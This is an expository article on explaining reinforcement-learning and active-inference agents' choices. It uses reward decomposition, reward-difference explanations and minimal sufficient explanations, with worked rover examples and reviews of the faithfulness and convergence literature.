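# Reward decomposition and expected free energy breakdowns as explanations of an agent's choices

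## What does an explanation of an agent's choice have to get right?

Reward decomposition and expected free energy breakdowns are two methods for explaining why an artificial agent chose one action over another. Both apply to agents that score each option with a single number and choose the option with the best score, and they explain the choice by splitting that number into named parts. Reward decomposition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory from neurobiology in which an agent acts on explicit probabilities about the world and about the outcomes it prefers. Two more general alternatives are Shapley values, which divide a score among its inputs using a rule from game theory, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence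 a neural network's output.

An explanation of an agent's choice can be wrong about what decided the action. Even an accurate explanation can fail if it doesn't show why the agent did A rather than B, which is what people usually want to know.

### Rewards, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to taking an action in a state, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. The Q-value of an action is the expected total future reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

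Take a rover at a fork on one side of a river, with treasure on the other side. It can cross an old bridge, which costs 1 unit of fuel, or drive a long detour, which costs 4. The detour always gets it there. The bridge holds nine times out of ten; the tenth time the rover crashes, which costs 10 and ends the trip. On the far side the rover's policy is to pick up the treasure, worth 10. So:

Q(bridge) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 7

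Q(detour) = −4 + 10 = 6

The rover takes the bridge. The words "follows its policy afterwards" matter here: if the policy were to drive past the treasure, the same two actions would have Q-values of −2 and −4. (Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The rover's is 1, so nothing shrinks.)

Real agents can seldom compute this sum because they don't know the rewards or transition probabilities at the start. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, instead moves its estimate of each Q-value slightly towards the reward just received plus the highest estimated Q-value for the next state. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values.

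### Hidden states, preferences and plans

The rover has a fixed chance of crashing and nothing to find out. Suppose instead that the bridge is either sound or rotten, and the rover can't tell which from the fork. The bridge's condition is then a hidden state, which the rover has to infer from observations. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and the active inference agents discussed here work in that setting.

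The agent needs a generative model to infer anything. This model gives explicit probabilities for how states change and what observations they produce. Suppose that, in the model, a bridge has a 0.1 chance of being rotten, and a camera inspection shows cracks on 80% of rotten bridges and 10% of sound ones. If the camera shows cracks, the chance that the bridge is rotten rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47.

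Active inference uses prior preferences instead of a reward function. As Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Inference*, these are a probability distribution over outcomes in which preferred outcomes have high probability. The logarithms of these probabilities serve as rewards. Suppose an agent assigns a prior probability of 0.90 to finding treasure, 0.09 to coming home empty-handed and 0.01 to crashing. The natural logarithms are about −0.1, −2.4 and −4.6, so the treasure scores 4.5 units higher than a crash. The agent then scores whole courses of action by expected free energy, which accounts for both preferred outcomes and expected information gain. Lower scores are better.

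In active inference papers, including Wilson and colleagues', a "policy" is a sequence of actions, such as "inspect, then cross". In reinforcement learning, it is a rule that covers every state, so it already specifies what to do if the agent finds cracks during the inspection. A fixed sequence doesn't specify this, although an agent can choose a new sequence after each observation. From here on, "policy" means the rule and "plan" means a sequence of actions.

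### Why A rather than B

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another they had expected (the foil). They often leave the foil unstated. "Because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving it closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would also be a reason to do that.

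The terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that to explain something is to give its causes. To explain why P happened rather than Q, he requires a causal difference: something that helped to bring P about and has no counterpart among the events that led up to Q's not happening. He defends this idea in a later paper, *Making a Difference*, with an example from David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Friendship was a cause of Lewis's going to Monash, but it does not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, because he had good friends at both. An invitation from Monash does explain it, provided Oxford did not invite him too. Lewis's own rule was looser, requiring only a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton objects that if both universities had invited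 Lewis, the Monash invitation would still satisfy this rule, since it would never have caused a move to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford.

Saving fuel explains why the rover chose the bridge rather than the detour. The treasure across the river doesn't explain this choice, because both routes lead to it. The treasure plays the same role here as the friends in Lewis's example.

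Lipton leaves open two questions that matter for agents. First, his condition is easiest to apply when both cases happened, as with two patients of whom only one fell ill, but an action not taken never happened. This is less of a problem for an agent that scores its options before choosing, because the rejected option has a score that can be compared with the chosen one's. The second question is harder. Lipton asks, without answering, what an explanation requires when several differences work against each other. The rover faces this problem because the bridge saves fuel but brings a risk of crashing and a one-in-ten chance of losing the treasure. When the differences are expressed as numbers in a common unit, we can at least subtract one from another, which a historian comparing Monash with Oxford cannot do.

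Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes a dispute between philosophers who think every scientific explanation is contrastive and those who think none really is. That dispute doesn't need settling here, because a user who asks why the agent chose A rather than B is asking a contrastive question either way. Miller's practical warning matters more. Much of the work he reviewed takes up contrastive questions but doesn't look for the difference between the two cases. A user given two complete explanations side by side still has to find that difference.

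### Faithfulness, and three demands

An explanation can cite a difference between the options and still be false. Suppose the operator reads that the rover took the bridge because it is the safer road, but by the rover's own numbers, all the danger is on the bridge.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's output, from plausible ones, which convince people. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Its users would do better at their task because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct answers, but the highlighting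 is unrelated to how the system reached those answers. So neither human approval nor human performance can measure faithfulness. Miller, however, allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to win someone's trust. An explanation that serves one of these aims should therefore not be assumed to serve the other.

The requirement that an explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process" cannot be tested as it stands, and the tests that researchers have built from it disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common tests can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. A small example shows how two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree. Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that the explanation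 picks out and measures how much the score falls (less is better). Comprehensiveness deletes those inputs and measures the same thing (more is better). Suppose word *a* adds 0.5 to a classifier's score, words *b* and *c* together add 0.8 but only when both are present, and the score is capped at 1. With all three words the score is 1. Keeping only *a* lowers it by 0.5 and keeping only *b* lowers it by 1, so sufficiency ranks *a* higher. Deleting *a* lowers it by 0.2 and deleting *b* lowers it by 0.5, so comprehensiveness ranks *b* higher. Neither test is mistaken, but they measure different properties of the model, so it is safer to state each demand on an explanation separately. Three demands matter for agents that choose by a score.

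The first is completeness: the parts add up to the score. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the reinforcement learning version, in which the Q-value is a sum of Q-values for separate kinds of reward,

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

where *s* is the state, *a* the action and *c* runs over the kinds. For the bridge the parts are −1 for fuel, −1 for crashes and 9 for treasure, which makes 7. (The word has other uses. Some authors, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, mean faithfulness in general by it, and for Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, an explanation is complete when it covers every necessary condition.) Completeness is easy to check and easy to satisfy dishonestly. Fuel +3, crashes −5 and treasure 9 also make 7.

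So each part must also be accurate, meaning that it measures the quantity in its label under the policy the agent actually follows. The invented breakdown fails because driving over the bridge does not yield 3 units of fuel. A subtler error is to calculate a part for a different policy. A treasure part of 9 is right only if the rover picks up the treasure when it arrives. If its policy is to drive past, the right figure is 0.

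The last requirement is that removing a reason changes the choice in the way the explanation implies. Here are the rover's scores with one kind of reward removed at a time and its behaviour on the far side held fixed.

| Struck out | Q(bridge) | Q(detour) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 | 6 | bridge |
| fuel | 8 | 10 | detour |
| crashes | 8 | 6 | bridge |
| treasure | −2 | −4 | bridge |

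Treasure is by far the largest part of the bridge's score, but removing it doesn't change the choice, which depends on fuel, a small part. Explaining the choice by listing the parts of Q(bridge) from largest to smallest would put the wrong part first, even though every number was correct.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. It inserts a single factor into a prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the factor. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the factor exactly when the decision changes. When either of two reasons would have been enough, removing only one doesn't change the choice. For example, a toll of 3 on the detour would lower its score to 3. Removing fuel would then still leave the bridge ahead, 8 to 7, and removing the toll would leave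 it ahead, 7 to 6. The detour would win, 10 to 8, only if both were removed. An explanation that presents fuel alone as decisive therefore fails the test, while one that presents fuel and the toll as each sufficient passes.

Deciding which removals are fair is another problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that attributions predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance, and that the interventions be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Removing a term from a sum doesn't raise this concern, but blanking out part of a camera image may well do so, because the network's response to an image unlike any in its training data may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones.

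### Reading the score and fitting an account afterwards

Surveys of the field divide explanations into intrinsic and post-hoc. Intrinsic explanations come from a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Milani and colleagues define post-hoc explanations as those that require building an additional model to explain the first. They caution that an explanation based on a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a neural policy, describes the surrogate rather than the policy, even when the imitation is good. They are even more wary of systems that learn from human examples to produce reasons in fluent language, with nothing to tie those reasons to the agent's decision-making.

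For agents that score their options, the useful distinction is between explanations made of the numbers the agent compared and explanations fitted to its behaviour later. Khan compares the two quantitatively in satellite scheduling, where an optimiser decides which images to take and when to send them to the ground. To answer "why not this order?", Khan's method forces the order into the schedule and runs the solver again. If no schedule is possible, it drops constraints one at a time until it has a minimal set that still blocks the order. If one is possible, it reports which other orders would have to go and how much value would be lost. All 15 of the constraints it cited held up when checked. A separate explanation layer gave reasons that were not causes in 29% of cases, and missed part of the explanation in every rejection that had more than one cause. The test covered a single scheduling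 instance, and the 29% depends on the explanation layer Khan chose for comparison. The 15 out of 15 result nearly follows from the design, but that is also an argument for the design, since it takes its reasons from the solver's own constraints.

Wilson and colleagues claim the same advantage for active inference. Beliefs, preferences, predictions and plans are all explicit probabilities, so an observer can inspect each of them and reconstruct why the agent acted. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept this only provisionally, because they think a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. They point out that researchers once made this claim about attention weights (which set how much a language model draws on each word of its input) before later studies cast doubt on it. An observer who can read every variable in an agent may still not know which combination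 of variables decided the action, or whether each part is labelled correctly.

### Faithful to the agent, not to the world

All three demands concern how an explanation relates to the agent, not how the agent relates to its surroundings. If the bridge actually gives way half the time, crossing it is worth −1 + 5 − 5 = −1, and the rover has made a bad choice. A faithful breakdown of that choice still puts the crash part at −1 and the total at 7, because the rover chose the bridge by comparing that 7 with the detour's 6. Jacovi and Goldberg argue similarly that one should be able to explain a classifier's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, so they keep correct answers out of tests of faithfulness. Wilson and colleagues trace unexpected behaviour in an active inference agent to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in its model, never to its decision rule. In reinforcement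 learning, the error may be in the learned Q-values, with no explicit model to inspect. An engineer who sees a crash part of −1 for a bridge that fails half the time knows which number to correct, whereas an explanation adjusted to fit the facts would have hidden the error.

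## When are the parts of a decomposed Q-value correct?

The rover's fuel, crash and treasure parts came from arithmetic, because the example supplied every probability. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the parts of its Q-values. Some learning rules produce parts that add up exactly to the total Q-value but describe behaviour the agent never shows.

### One policy for every part

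With reward decomposition, the agent receives a vector at each step instead of a single number. The vector has one entry, R_c(s, a), for each reward component c. Driving onto the bridge gives −1 under fuel, and if the bridge gives way, −10 under crashes. The agent still maximizes the plain sum of the entries,

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a).

Let Q_c^π(s, a) be the expected future reward of type c alone when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy π. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write out the proof that these values add up to the ordinary Q-value. Without the optional weights on the components, it runs:

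Q^π(s, a) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

= E_π[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_c R_c(s_t, a_t) ]

= Σ_c E_π[ Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t, a_t) ]

= Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a).

Here E_π is the average over everything that can happen under π, *t* counts time steps and γ is the discount factor. The second line substitutes the definition of the reward. The third regroups the terms, which is valid because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This holds even when the components depend on each other, so the rover's crash and treasure parts still add even though it can never both crash and reach the treasure.

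The proof requires every component to use the same discount factor and the same policy. Learning rules go wrong when they evaluate each component under the policy that would be best for that component alone. For the crash component, for example, that policy would have the rover always take the detour. Values calculated under several such policies need not add up to the Q-values of the policy the agent actually follows.

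### Three update rules

Researchers split rewards to help agents learn long before they did it to explain choices. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and Q-values, and had a central arbitrator choose the action with the highest summed Q-value. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks to apply the idea to the video game Ms. Pac-Man. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) credits Erwig and colleagues (2018) with extending the idea from faster learning to explanation.

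In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) then asked which learning rules give parts fit to show to a user. They wrote three rules as versions of one algorithm, differing in a single line.

The shared lines work as follows. In state s_t the agent takes action a_t, receives the reward vector and arrives in state s_{t+1}. It picks its next action, a_{t+1}, by taking the action with the highest total most of the time and a random one with probability ε. (This is called ε-greedy exploration.) For each component the algorithm then selects an action a′ in the new state and updates its estimate:

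Q_c(s_t, a_t) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s_t, a_t) + α [ r_{t,c} + γ Q_c(s_{t+1}, a′) ]

As in ordinary Q-learning, the estimate moves towards a target, here the number in square brackets. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves. The rules differ only in a′:

- HRA, the hybrid reward architecture of van Seijen and colleagues, uses a′ = argmax_a Q_c(s_{t+1}, a), the action that is best for component c alone.
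- drSARSA uses a′ = a_{t+1}, the action the agent really takes next, exploration included.
- drQ, or decomposed reward Q-learning, uses a′ = argmax_a Σ_c Q_c(s_{t+1}, a), the action with the highest total. Every component gets the same a′.

(The published pseudo-code has the current state inside the argmax, but the text of the paper makes clear that it should be the next one.)

The rover needs a second decision before these rules can disagree. Suppose that on the far bank it can either collect the treasure, worth 10, or drive to a depot and refuel, worth 3 under fuel, and that either one ends the trip. The best policy collects the treasure. Suppose also that a rover that is still exploring drives to the depot one time in ten. The three rules then settle on these values:

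| Rule | Bridge: fuel | Bridge: crashes | Bridge: treasure | Bridge: total | Detour: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | −1 | −1 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| HRA | 1.7 | −1 | 9 | 9.7 | 9 |
| drSARSA | −0.73 | −1 | 8.1 | 6.37 | 5.3 |

HRA's fuel part is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, because refuelling is the best action on the far bank if only fuel counts. Its treasure part is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because collecting the treasure is best if only treasure counts. The rover can't do both. An operator who reads the HRA row would conclude that crossing the bridge gains fuel, which is false under any policy this rover will follow.

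All three rovers take the bridge, and in every row the parts add up exactly to the total. HRA always passes this completeness check because it defines its score as the sum of its parts. The HRA breakdown is also faithful in one sense, since the agent did compare 9.7 with 9, and the 1.7 went into that comparison. But the breakdown is inaccurate, because 1.7 isn't the fuel this rover will use or gain.

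The drSARSA row has a milder fault. Its parts are accurate for a rover that sometimes wanders off to the depot while exploring, but operators usually switch exploration off when they deploy an agent, and the treasure part should then be 9. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less during training doesn't fix this. Explaining why the rover prefers the bridge to the detour requires a good estimate of the detour's value, and a rover that rarely tries the detour won't have one.

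### What goes wrong when each part has its own plan

van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA does not learn the true Q-values, and say so. They started from the observation that two very different value functions can lead to the same policy, so an agent might as well learn the easier one. In one of their tests, an agent collects five fruits scattered over ten possible places on a grid. They gave each place its own reward component, which depends on little more than the agent's position and one fruit. The same network did clearly better with ten components than with a single reward. For explanation, though, value functions that lead to the same policy are not interchangeable. The drQ and HRA rows in the table lead to the same policy, and only one of them is true.

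HRA's errors are always overestimates, because adding up the best value for each component can never give less than the best value of the sum. They occur whenever the components have different best actions. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can leave an agent stuck. Suppose the agent can stay where it is, reach a first goal or reach a second, with each goal worth 10 and ending the episode, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Going to either goal scores 10. Staying scores 0.9 × 10 for each component, or 18 in total, because each component's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that component's goal on the next step. The agent therefore stays, and since the calculation is the same at every step, it never reaches either goal.

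They call such a state an attractor. With two equal goals, one appears as soon as γ exceeds 0.5. They also found attractors in a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. With γ at 0.9, the agent walked to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because the fruits it might collect later counted for much less.

One remedy is to evaluate all the components under a policy that none of them chooses. Van Seijen and colleagues tried the uniformly random policy. The parts then add up to the Q-value of an agent that acts at random, and this version of HRA did best in the fruit task. But the parts would make an odd explanation, because they correctly describe a policy that the agent doesn't follow. For example, the treasure part for the bridge would be 4.5 if the rover tossed a coin between treasure and depot.

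Laroche and colleagues proposed a better method, empathic planning, which uses the same target as drQ and evaluates every component at the action the whole agent prefers. They proved that the sum of the components then converges to the optimal Q-value, provided every component has access to the full state. HRA is fast because each component receives only part of the state, so it doesn't meet this condition. A component that receives only the agent's position and one fruit cannot determine which action is best overall, because that depends on the other fruits. RD², a neural method from 2020, also uses the action that is best for the sum. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) shows this by comparing RD²'s loss function with HRA's.

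### The convergence theorem

A guarantee about the sum is enough for an agent that only has to act well. An explanation needs a guarantee about each part, and Juozapaitis and colleagues supply one for drQ. Let π* be the optimal policy. Their theorem states that, with probability 1,

Q_c(s, a) → Q_c^{π*}(s, a) for every component c, state s and action a,

so the parts become correct for the policy that the agent ends up following. It requires three things:

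- The agent stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for every component, state and action.
- It updates every state-action pair infinitely often, including the pairs it considers bad.
- For each pair, the step sizes satisfy Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞.

The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so an estimate can recover from any starting point. The sum of their squares stays below 2, so the effect of chance shrinks to zero. A constant step size of 0.1 meets the first half of the condition but not the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating.

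The usual convergence proofs for Q-learning do not apply to the individual components. They require each update to be a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor. In drQ, the update for a single component may not be a contraction early in training, because the other components help choose a′. Suppose the rover's treasure estimate is still low and the depot looks best overall. The fuel component then has a target of 3 on the far bank. When the treasure estimate rises, the preferred action switches and the fuel target drops from 3 to 0, although nothing about fuel has changed.

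Juozapaitis and colleagues show that, after a finite number of updates, there is a contraction whose fixed point is the correct set of parts. The rover example makes this plausible. On the far bank, the true total is 10 for treasure and 3 for the depot. Once the estimates of both totals are off by less than 3.5, treasure must rank higher. From then on, drQ evaluates every component under one fixed policy, which is an ordinary estimation problem.

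The same picture suggests a problem with ties, which the theorem's wording does not address. If the depot were also worth 10, there would be two optimal policies with no gap in value between them. The bridge would be worth 7 under both, but its parts would be −1 for fuel, −1 for crashes and 9 for treasure under one policy, and 8 for fuel, −1 for crashes and 0 for treasure under the other. "The optimal policy" therefore does not determine a single set of parts, and small errors in the estimates could keep switching drQ between the two sets. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties are not, and with a near-tie the totals have to be very accurate before the parts can settle.

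### The Cliffworld test

For problems too large for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues adapt drQ to the deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known method that stores past experience and trains a neural network on random samples of it. Their version, drDQN, has a Q-function for each component, with parameters θ_c, and an older copy of each, with parameters θ′_c, that changes only now and then. Training reduces the squared gap between Q_c(s, a; θ_c) and the target

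y_c = r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺; θ′_c), where a⁺ = argmax_a′ Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′; θ′_c).

If the episode ends at s′, the target is r_c. Replacing a⁺ with the best action for each component gives a network version of HRA, and drawing a⁺ from the ε-greedy policy gives drDSARSA.

They compared the three in Cliffworld, a small grid whose cells can contain cliffs, monsters, gold bars or treasure, each of which is a reward component. A cliff gives a reward of −10, gold 10, the upper treasure 1 and the lower treasure 15. (The monster's reward is −2 in a caption of the paper and −20 in the text.) Stepping on a cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best policy goes around the cliffs and past the monster to the lower treasure.

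The grid is small enough to solve exactly, so the correct values of the parts can be calculated. At intervals during training, the researchers took the policy each agent would follow at that point, calculated the true parts under that policy, and measured their average absolute difference from the learned parts. This test is fair to HRA because a poor policy doesn't count as an error if the learned parts are correct for that policy. The error fell almost to zero for drDQN and drDSARSA but remained large for HRA. Learning curves averaged over five runs show that drDQN and drDSARSA also learned the best policy, while HRA did not.

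HRA's failure is easiest to see in the cell directly below the treasure. The correct move is up, but the HRA agent moves right, into the wall, repeatedly until the episode runs out. This is another example of the attractor described by Laroche and colleagues. HRA's treasure component is much the same as drDQN's, but HRA adds a large gold component for each of the three moves that don't end the episode. After bumping into the wall, the agent could in principle still get either the gold or the treasure, so each component counts its own reward. Moving up ends the episode and rules out the gold. If the gold were five steps away, with the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiment, moving right would score about 0.99 × 15 + 0.99⁵ × 10 ≈ 24.4, against 15 for moving up.

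The faulty parts were useful here because they show why the agent is stuck, which a single Q-value of 24.4 would not. A developer who knows how HRA works can use them to diagnose the problem, but a user who takes them as a forecast will wrongly expect the agent to come back with gold and treasure.

Cliffworld is strong evidence against HRA, but it does not separate drQ from drSARSA, whose parts came out nearly the same. The objection to drSARSA therefore rests on the argument about exploration. Cliffworld also provides little evidence about neural networks in general, because the networks tested had no hidden layers and their input only marked which cell the agent was in. Such a network has a separate weight for every combination of cell and action, so it is effectively a table. The test confirms that the update rules behave as the theory predicts when the agent does not have to generalize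 from one state to another.

### When a network has to generalize

In a neural network, an update for one state changes the estimates for many others, so the theorem no longer applies. The parts can also be wrong when the total is accurate, because their errors can cancel.

MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI provide some measurements for actor-critic agents, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Such agents can handle continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, where listing every option is impossible. The researchers give the critic one output per reward component, train each output on its own reward, and add the outputs together before improving the actor. All the outputs evaluate the same policy, the actor's current one, so HRA's mistake doesn't arise.

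They apply this to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and they treat this bonus as one more component. A complete breakdown of such an agent's score therefore includes a term unrelated to the task.

Soft actor-critic also guards against overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate, which needs care when the Q-value is decomposed. Suppose one critic gives −1 for fuel and 9 for treasure, and the other gives −3 and 12. The totals are 8 and 9, so the lower estimate is 8. Taking the lower number for each component separately gives −3 and 9, or 6, which neither critic estimated. This is HRA's error with minima in place of maxima. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid it by taking all the components from the critic with the lower total. With this correction, and a training method that stops one component's errors from overwhelming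 the others, their agent matched or slightly beat the undecomposed one across eight simulated tasks. However, it trained more slowly, at 26 steps per second on one walking task compared with 174 for the undecomposed agent.

Equal performance doesn't show that the parts are right, so the researchers compared the predicted parts with the rewards that agents then received. In a simulated spacecraft landing, the prediction for the landing reward went flat at the end of the episode when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the reward, and the agent's observations do not change during that wait, so the critic's inputs did not show how much of it had passed. The researchers then trained two separate predictors of the landing reward, one with the original inputs and one that also received the time since the craft came to rest. Over the last 25 steps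 of successful landings, the extra input cut the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true values from 0.521 to 0.996. Changing the update rule could not have achieved this, because the original inputs lacked the necessary information about the state.

They found another error in the crash part, which drifted above zero after the agent had learned to land, although a crash can only lose the agent points. Forcing the estimate to stay at or below zero made it easier to interpret and did not affect how well the agent learned. Watching the agent fly would not have revealed the error. Juozapaitis and colleagues had earlier seen much larger errors of this kind in an HRA agent, with large positive values for pure penalties. They traced these to Adam, a standard optimizer, which can produce small positive estimates early in training that later targets amplify. Errors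 in size are harder to notice than wrong signs, because a treasure part of 6 that should be 9 still looks reasonable.

The clearest sign that the parts can be harder to learn than the total comes from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its episodes seldom end early, but when one does, all future rewards stop at once. The decomposed critic's errors on these rare events were large enough to disrupt training. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary critic may have been less affected because the reward for moving forward and the penalty for moving the legs partly cancel in the total. If so, an agent's total Q-value can be reasonably accurate even when its parts are inaccurate.

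Comparing predictions with rewards received is also limited to the actions that the agent takes, whereas a contrastive question is about an action it didn't take. To check the parts for the detour, somebody has to send the rover down it, let its policy take over from there and average each kind of reward over many trips. This is much easier in a simulator than at a real river.

More recent work has extended decomposed critics, mainly to make learning easier. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains a critic with a separate value for each reward component. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) splits the critic by goal so that a simple network can handle goal sequences of any length, and cites Juozapaitis and colleagues to justify summing the parts. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026)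 uses separate outputs for grasping and for the overall task, and describes this as HRA. HRA combined separate outputs with separate maximization. Only the separate maximization distorts the parts, so anyone who wants to use such outputs as explanations should check how they are maximized rather than rely on the name.

### Evaluating a policy after training

drQ's theorem was hard to prove because the policy changes while the agent learns. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, avoid this problem by starting from a finished policy and learning what follows from each action under it. Their method covers rejected actions as well as chosen ones, and it splits the Q-value by time step as well as by reward component. For the bridge, it would give −1 for fuel and −1 for crashes at the first step, and 9 for treasure at the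 second. They prove that the learning rule converges when the estimates are stored in a table.

The breakdown stops after a chosen number of steps, H, and leaves out a remainder. When every reward lies between −1 and 1, the remainder is at most γ^H / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, this bound is about 37 after 100 steps and 0.7 after 500, so a short horizon can leave out much of the score.

Learning the parts separately has another drawback. The parts then describe what the policy leads to, which may differ from the numbers the agent compared when it chose. The rover that underestimates how often the bridge fails has a crash part of −1, but a separate evaluation based on real crossings would give the true value of −5. That value helps someone decide whether to let the rover cross, but it doesn't explain the rover's choice.

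## How do reward differences answer "why A rather than B"?

Once an agent has a Q-value for each reward component, comparing two of its actions takes one subtraction per component. In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, called the resulting list a reward difference explanation, or RDX. If the agent chose A in state *s* and somebody asks about B, the entry for component *c* is

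Δ_c(s, A, B) = Q_c(s, A) − Q_c(s, B).

Positive entries are advantages of A, and negative entries are disadvantages. Because the parts of each Q-value add up, the entries add up too, to Q(s, A) − Q(s, B), which is the margin by which the agent prefers A. For the rover's choice of the bridge over the detour, they are:

- fuel: −1 − (−4) = +3
- crashes: −1 − 0 = −1
- treasure: 9 − 10 = −1

The margin is 1, which matches the difference between the scores of 7 and 6. Treasure was by far the largest part of the bridge's score, but it counts slightly against the bridge in this comparison because the rover reaches the treasure only nine times in ten by that route.

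Subtraction removes whatever the two actions have in common. A bonus of 100 for ending the trip, whether at the treasure or in the river, would raise both scores by 100, so the bonus entry in the difference would be zero. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) bases a prediction method on the same fact. It treats two models of the future as equivalent if they differ by the same amount for every action, since that difference could not affect any choice.

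An RDX therefore has the form that Lipton's difference condition requires, and *BXRL* (2026) adopts that condition for contrastive explanations of reinforcement learning agents. But Lipton left open what to do when differences work against each other, and a list of differences doesn't settle that. This matters little when there are only two components. In an Atari example from *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent moves left rather than moving left and firing. The difference is +0.396 for the component concerned with a gopher and −0.047 for the one concerned with the ground, so the gopher component determines the choice. With several components on each side, the reader has to add up the differences to compare the two sides.

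### Minimal sufficient explanations

Long lists are common. One system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 used more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth. To shorten such a list, Juozapaitis and colleagues pick out a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX. It has a positive half, MSX+, which is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Write *d* for the total size of the disadvantages:

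d = Σ |Δ_c|, over the components with Δ_c < 0

MSX+ = the smallest set M with Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d.

A program can find this set without a search by sorting the advantages from largest to smallest and adding them one at a time until their total exceeds *d*. No smaller set could work, because the *k* largest advantages have the highest total of any *k* advantages.

The negative half, MSX−, shows why the positive half has to be as big as it is. Take the smallest member out of MSX+ and add up the rest. The result, *v*, is the just-insufficient advantage:

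v = Σ_{c∈MSX+} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX+} Δ_c

MSX− = the smallest set M with Σ_{c∈M} (−Δ_c) > v.

If an agent's two actions, A and B, differ by +6, +4, +1, −5 and −3 on five components, the agent prefers A by 3. The disadvantages total *d* = 8. The largest advantage, 6, isn't enough to exceed that, but 6 + 4 = 10 is, so MSX+ = {6, 4} and the +1 is left out. Without the 4, MSX+ totals *v* = 6. The largest disadvantage, 5, doesn't exceed *v*, but 5 + 3 = 8 does, so MSX− = {5, 3}. The user sees four bars on a chart, only one fewer than the full five. If the disadvantages had been −7 and −1, *d* and *v* would have been the same, but MSX− would have contained only the 7.

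Ties make the choice of bars partly arbitrary. Among sets of equal size, Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the larger total, then go by alphabetical order. For the rover, fuel alone outweighs *d* = 2, so MSX+ is fuel, *v* is 0, and MSX− needs just one disadvantage of any size. Crashes and treasure are both at −1, so the operator reads about the risk of crashing and not about the lost treasure only because C comes before T. Learned values rarely tie exactly, but when they are close, a small estimation error can determine which bar is shown.

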